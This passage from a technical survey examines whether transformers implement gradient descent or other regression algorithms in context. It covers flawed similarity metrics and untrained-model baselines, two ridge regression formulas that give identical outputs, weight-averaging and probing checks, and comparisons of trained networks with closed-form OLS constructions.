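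Deutch and colleagues computed both scores for a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters, an untrained one, and one that kept only the trained embeddings and normalisation layers. The averages over their five datasets follow.

| Model | Attention outputs | Attention maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Trained embeddings and normalisation only | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |

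An untrained model cannot learn from examples in its prompt, so its score of 0.09 for attention outputs cannot reflect a learned form of gradient descent. The trained model got the same score, which is therefore not evidence that it learned one. For attention maps, the trained model scored higher than the untrained one on three of the five datasets and almost the same on the other two. The paper's statement that untrained models do at least as well holds for attention outputs but not for attention maps. The comparison also omits a sixth dataset, AGNews, on which the trained model had its highest scores by both measures.

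Deutch and colleagues also found a flaw in the original score for attention outputs. Dai and colleagues had rescaled each output to length 1 before subtracting. Let z be the output without examples, and let two random, unrelated changes r and r′ each have a squared length of 3‖z‖². Both changed outputs then have length 2‖z‖, and after rescaling, the differences are

(r − z)/(2‖z‖) and (r′ − z)/(2‖z‖)

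The two differences have a cosine of 1/4, although the changes have nothing in common, because subtraction no longer removes z and leaves −z in both. With larger random changes, the cosine approaches 1/2. Without the rescaling, the trained model's average over six datasets fell from 0.187 to 0.102. The residual cosine of two weak predictors has the same problem, because both residuals contain the label.

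Comparing raw attention maps can also reverse a ranking. Deutch and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with a variant that updates each layer from its own intermediate prediction, without gradients from later layers. Ordinary fine-tuning was more similar to in-context learning when they compared the raw maps (an average of 0.435 against 0.283), but the variant was more similar when they compared changes in the maps (0.336 against 0.267). The changes are the better guide, because a large part of the raw maps is the same before and after any learning. However, they could not rule out that the variant scored higher for incidental reasons, such as its larger gradients.

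None of this refutes the regression results. Deutch and colleagues point out that "gradient descent" in those results means updating a small linear model fitted to the context, whereas Dai and colleagues used the term to mean updating the language model itself.

### Identical outputs from different procedures

Even perfect agreement on every metric and every prompt would leave the procedure open. Ridge regression has a second formula that inverts an n × n matrix instead of a d × d one:

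w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y

In the running example, XXᵀ + I = [2 1; 1 3]. Its inverse times the labels (2, 3) gives (0.6, 0.8), one coefficient for each example. Multiplying by Xᵀ gives 0.6·(1, 0) + 0.8·(1, 1) = (1.4, 0.8), the same weights as before. The two formulas agree for every context when λ is above zero, so output tests can't identify which one a network uses, even with changed labels or unfamiliar inputs. But their intermediate results differ, since this formula computes (0.6, 0.8) and the other computes Xᵀy = (5, 3).

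One internal check compares the trained network's weights with weights constructed by hand to carry out the algorithm. For a single layer of linear attention, *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* averaged the trained weights with weights constructed to perform one gradient step, and found that the averaged network had the same loss as the trained and constructed networks.

The trained weights needed rescaling before averaging. The layer's prediction is p times the sum of yᵢ(xᵢᵀMx_query), where p is a number and M a matrix. A layer with p = 1 and M = 0.2I takes a gradient step of size 0.2, and so does one with p = 10 and M = 0.02I. Averaging the two gives p = 5.5 and M = 0.11I, a step of size 0.605. In the running example, the averaged layer would have weights of about (3.0, 1.8) instead of (1.0, 0.6). If both layers are first rescaled to have the same p, their average also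 takes a step of size 0.2.

For a layer of this form, however, the check adds little. The outputs over all prompts already determine the product pM, so two layers with the same outputs must have the same weights up to scale. The check is more informative in deep networks, where many arrangements of weights give the same outputs, but it is also harder to pass. In the paper's five-layer network, averaging raised the loss even after simple rescaling. This does not rule out the reference algorithm, since the network's weights may implement the same computation in a different arrangement. Averaging worked for a two-layer network that used the same weights in both layers, with GD++ as the reference.

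In the same paper, the researchers also applied a trained single layer several times in a row, although training had used it only once. When they multiplied each update by 0.75, the loss fell just as it did for repeated gradient steps. This is better evidence that the layer computes a repeatable update, and not only a good final answer.

The probes described in section 1 provide another internal check. Akyürek and colleagues used them to recover Xᵀy and the OLS weights from their network's layers. As a control, they also probed a transformer trained on problems that all had the same weight vector, which it could solve without learning from the context. The probes recovered Xᵀy much less well from that network.

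Probing for Xᵀy or the OLS weights cannot distinguish the main candidates, because gradient descent, Iterative Newton and direct inversion all use Xᵀy and lead to the OLS weights. Better targets would be vectors such as SXᵀy and S²Xᵀy. After three gradient steps from zero, the highest power of S that multiplies Xᵀy is 2, whereas after three Newton updates it is 15. A study could measure how quickly higher powers become recoverable across layers. To show that the network uses a recovered quantity, the study would still need to alter that quantity inside the network and check that the prediction changes as expected.

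Recent comparisons with closed-form constructions show how much we can miss by comparing only outputs. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* reports ten training runs of one small network design. The test errors, measured against OLS predictions, ranged from 0.00063 to 0.00267, at most about 0.1% of the variance of those predictions. By SPD, all ten networks match OLS very closely.

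The paper also reports results from applying the division test from section 2 to each network's second normalisation layer. The correlations ranged from −0.005 to 0.93, and the most accurate network had a correlation of only 0.51. Across the ten runs, the rank correlation between accuracy and this measure was about 0.16, so how well a network matches OLS barely predicts whether it divides at that point. A network with a low correlation might still divide elsewhere.

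In one run with a correlation of 0.91, the paper found that a single number in the network's final internal state had a correlation of −0.994 with the OLS prediction. The network's predictions stayed close to OLS when only that number contributed to the output. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, but the mechanism does not account for all of the network's accuracy. A correlation of 0.994 leaves about 1.2% of the variance unexplained, whereas the whole network's error was about 0.04%, so other parts of the network must correct most of the main mechanism's error.

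The construction itself has a similar shortfall because it treats the query as an additional example with label zero. The effect shrinks as the context grows, but with 50 examples this alone would still produce a squared error of roughly 0.01, several times that of the least accurate trained network. None of the ten networks can therefore be following the construction exactly as written. Hagiwara's later construction removes this error by masking the query out of the sums over the context.
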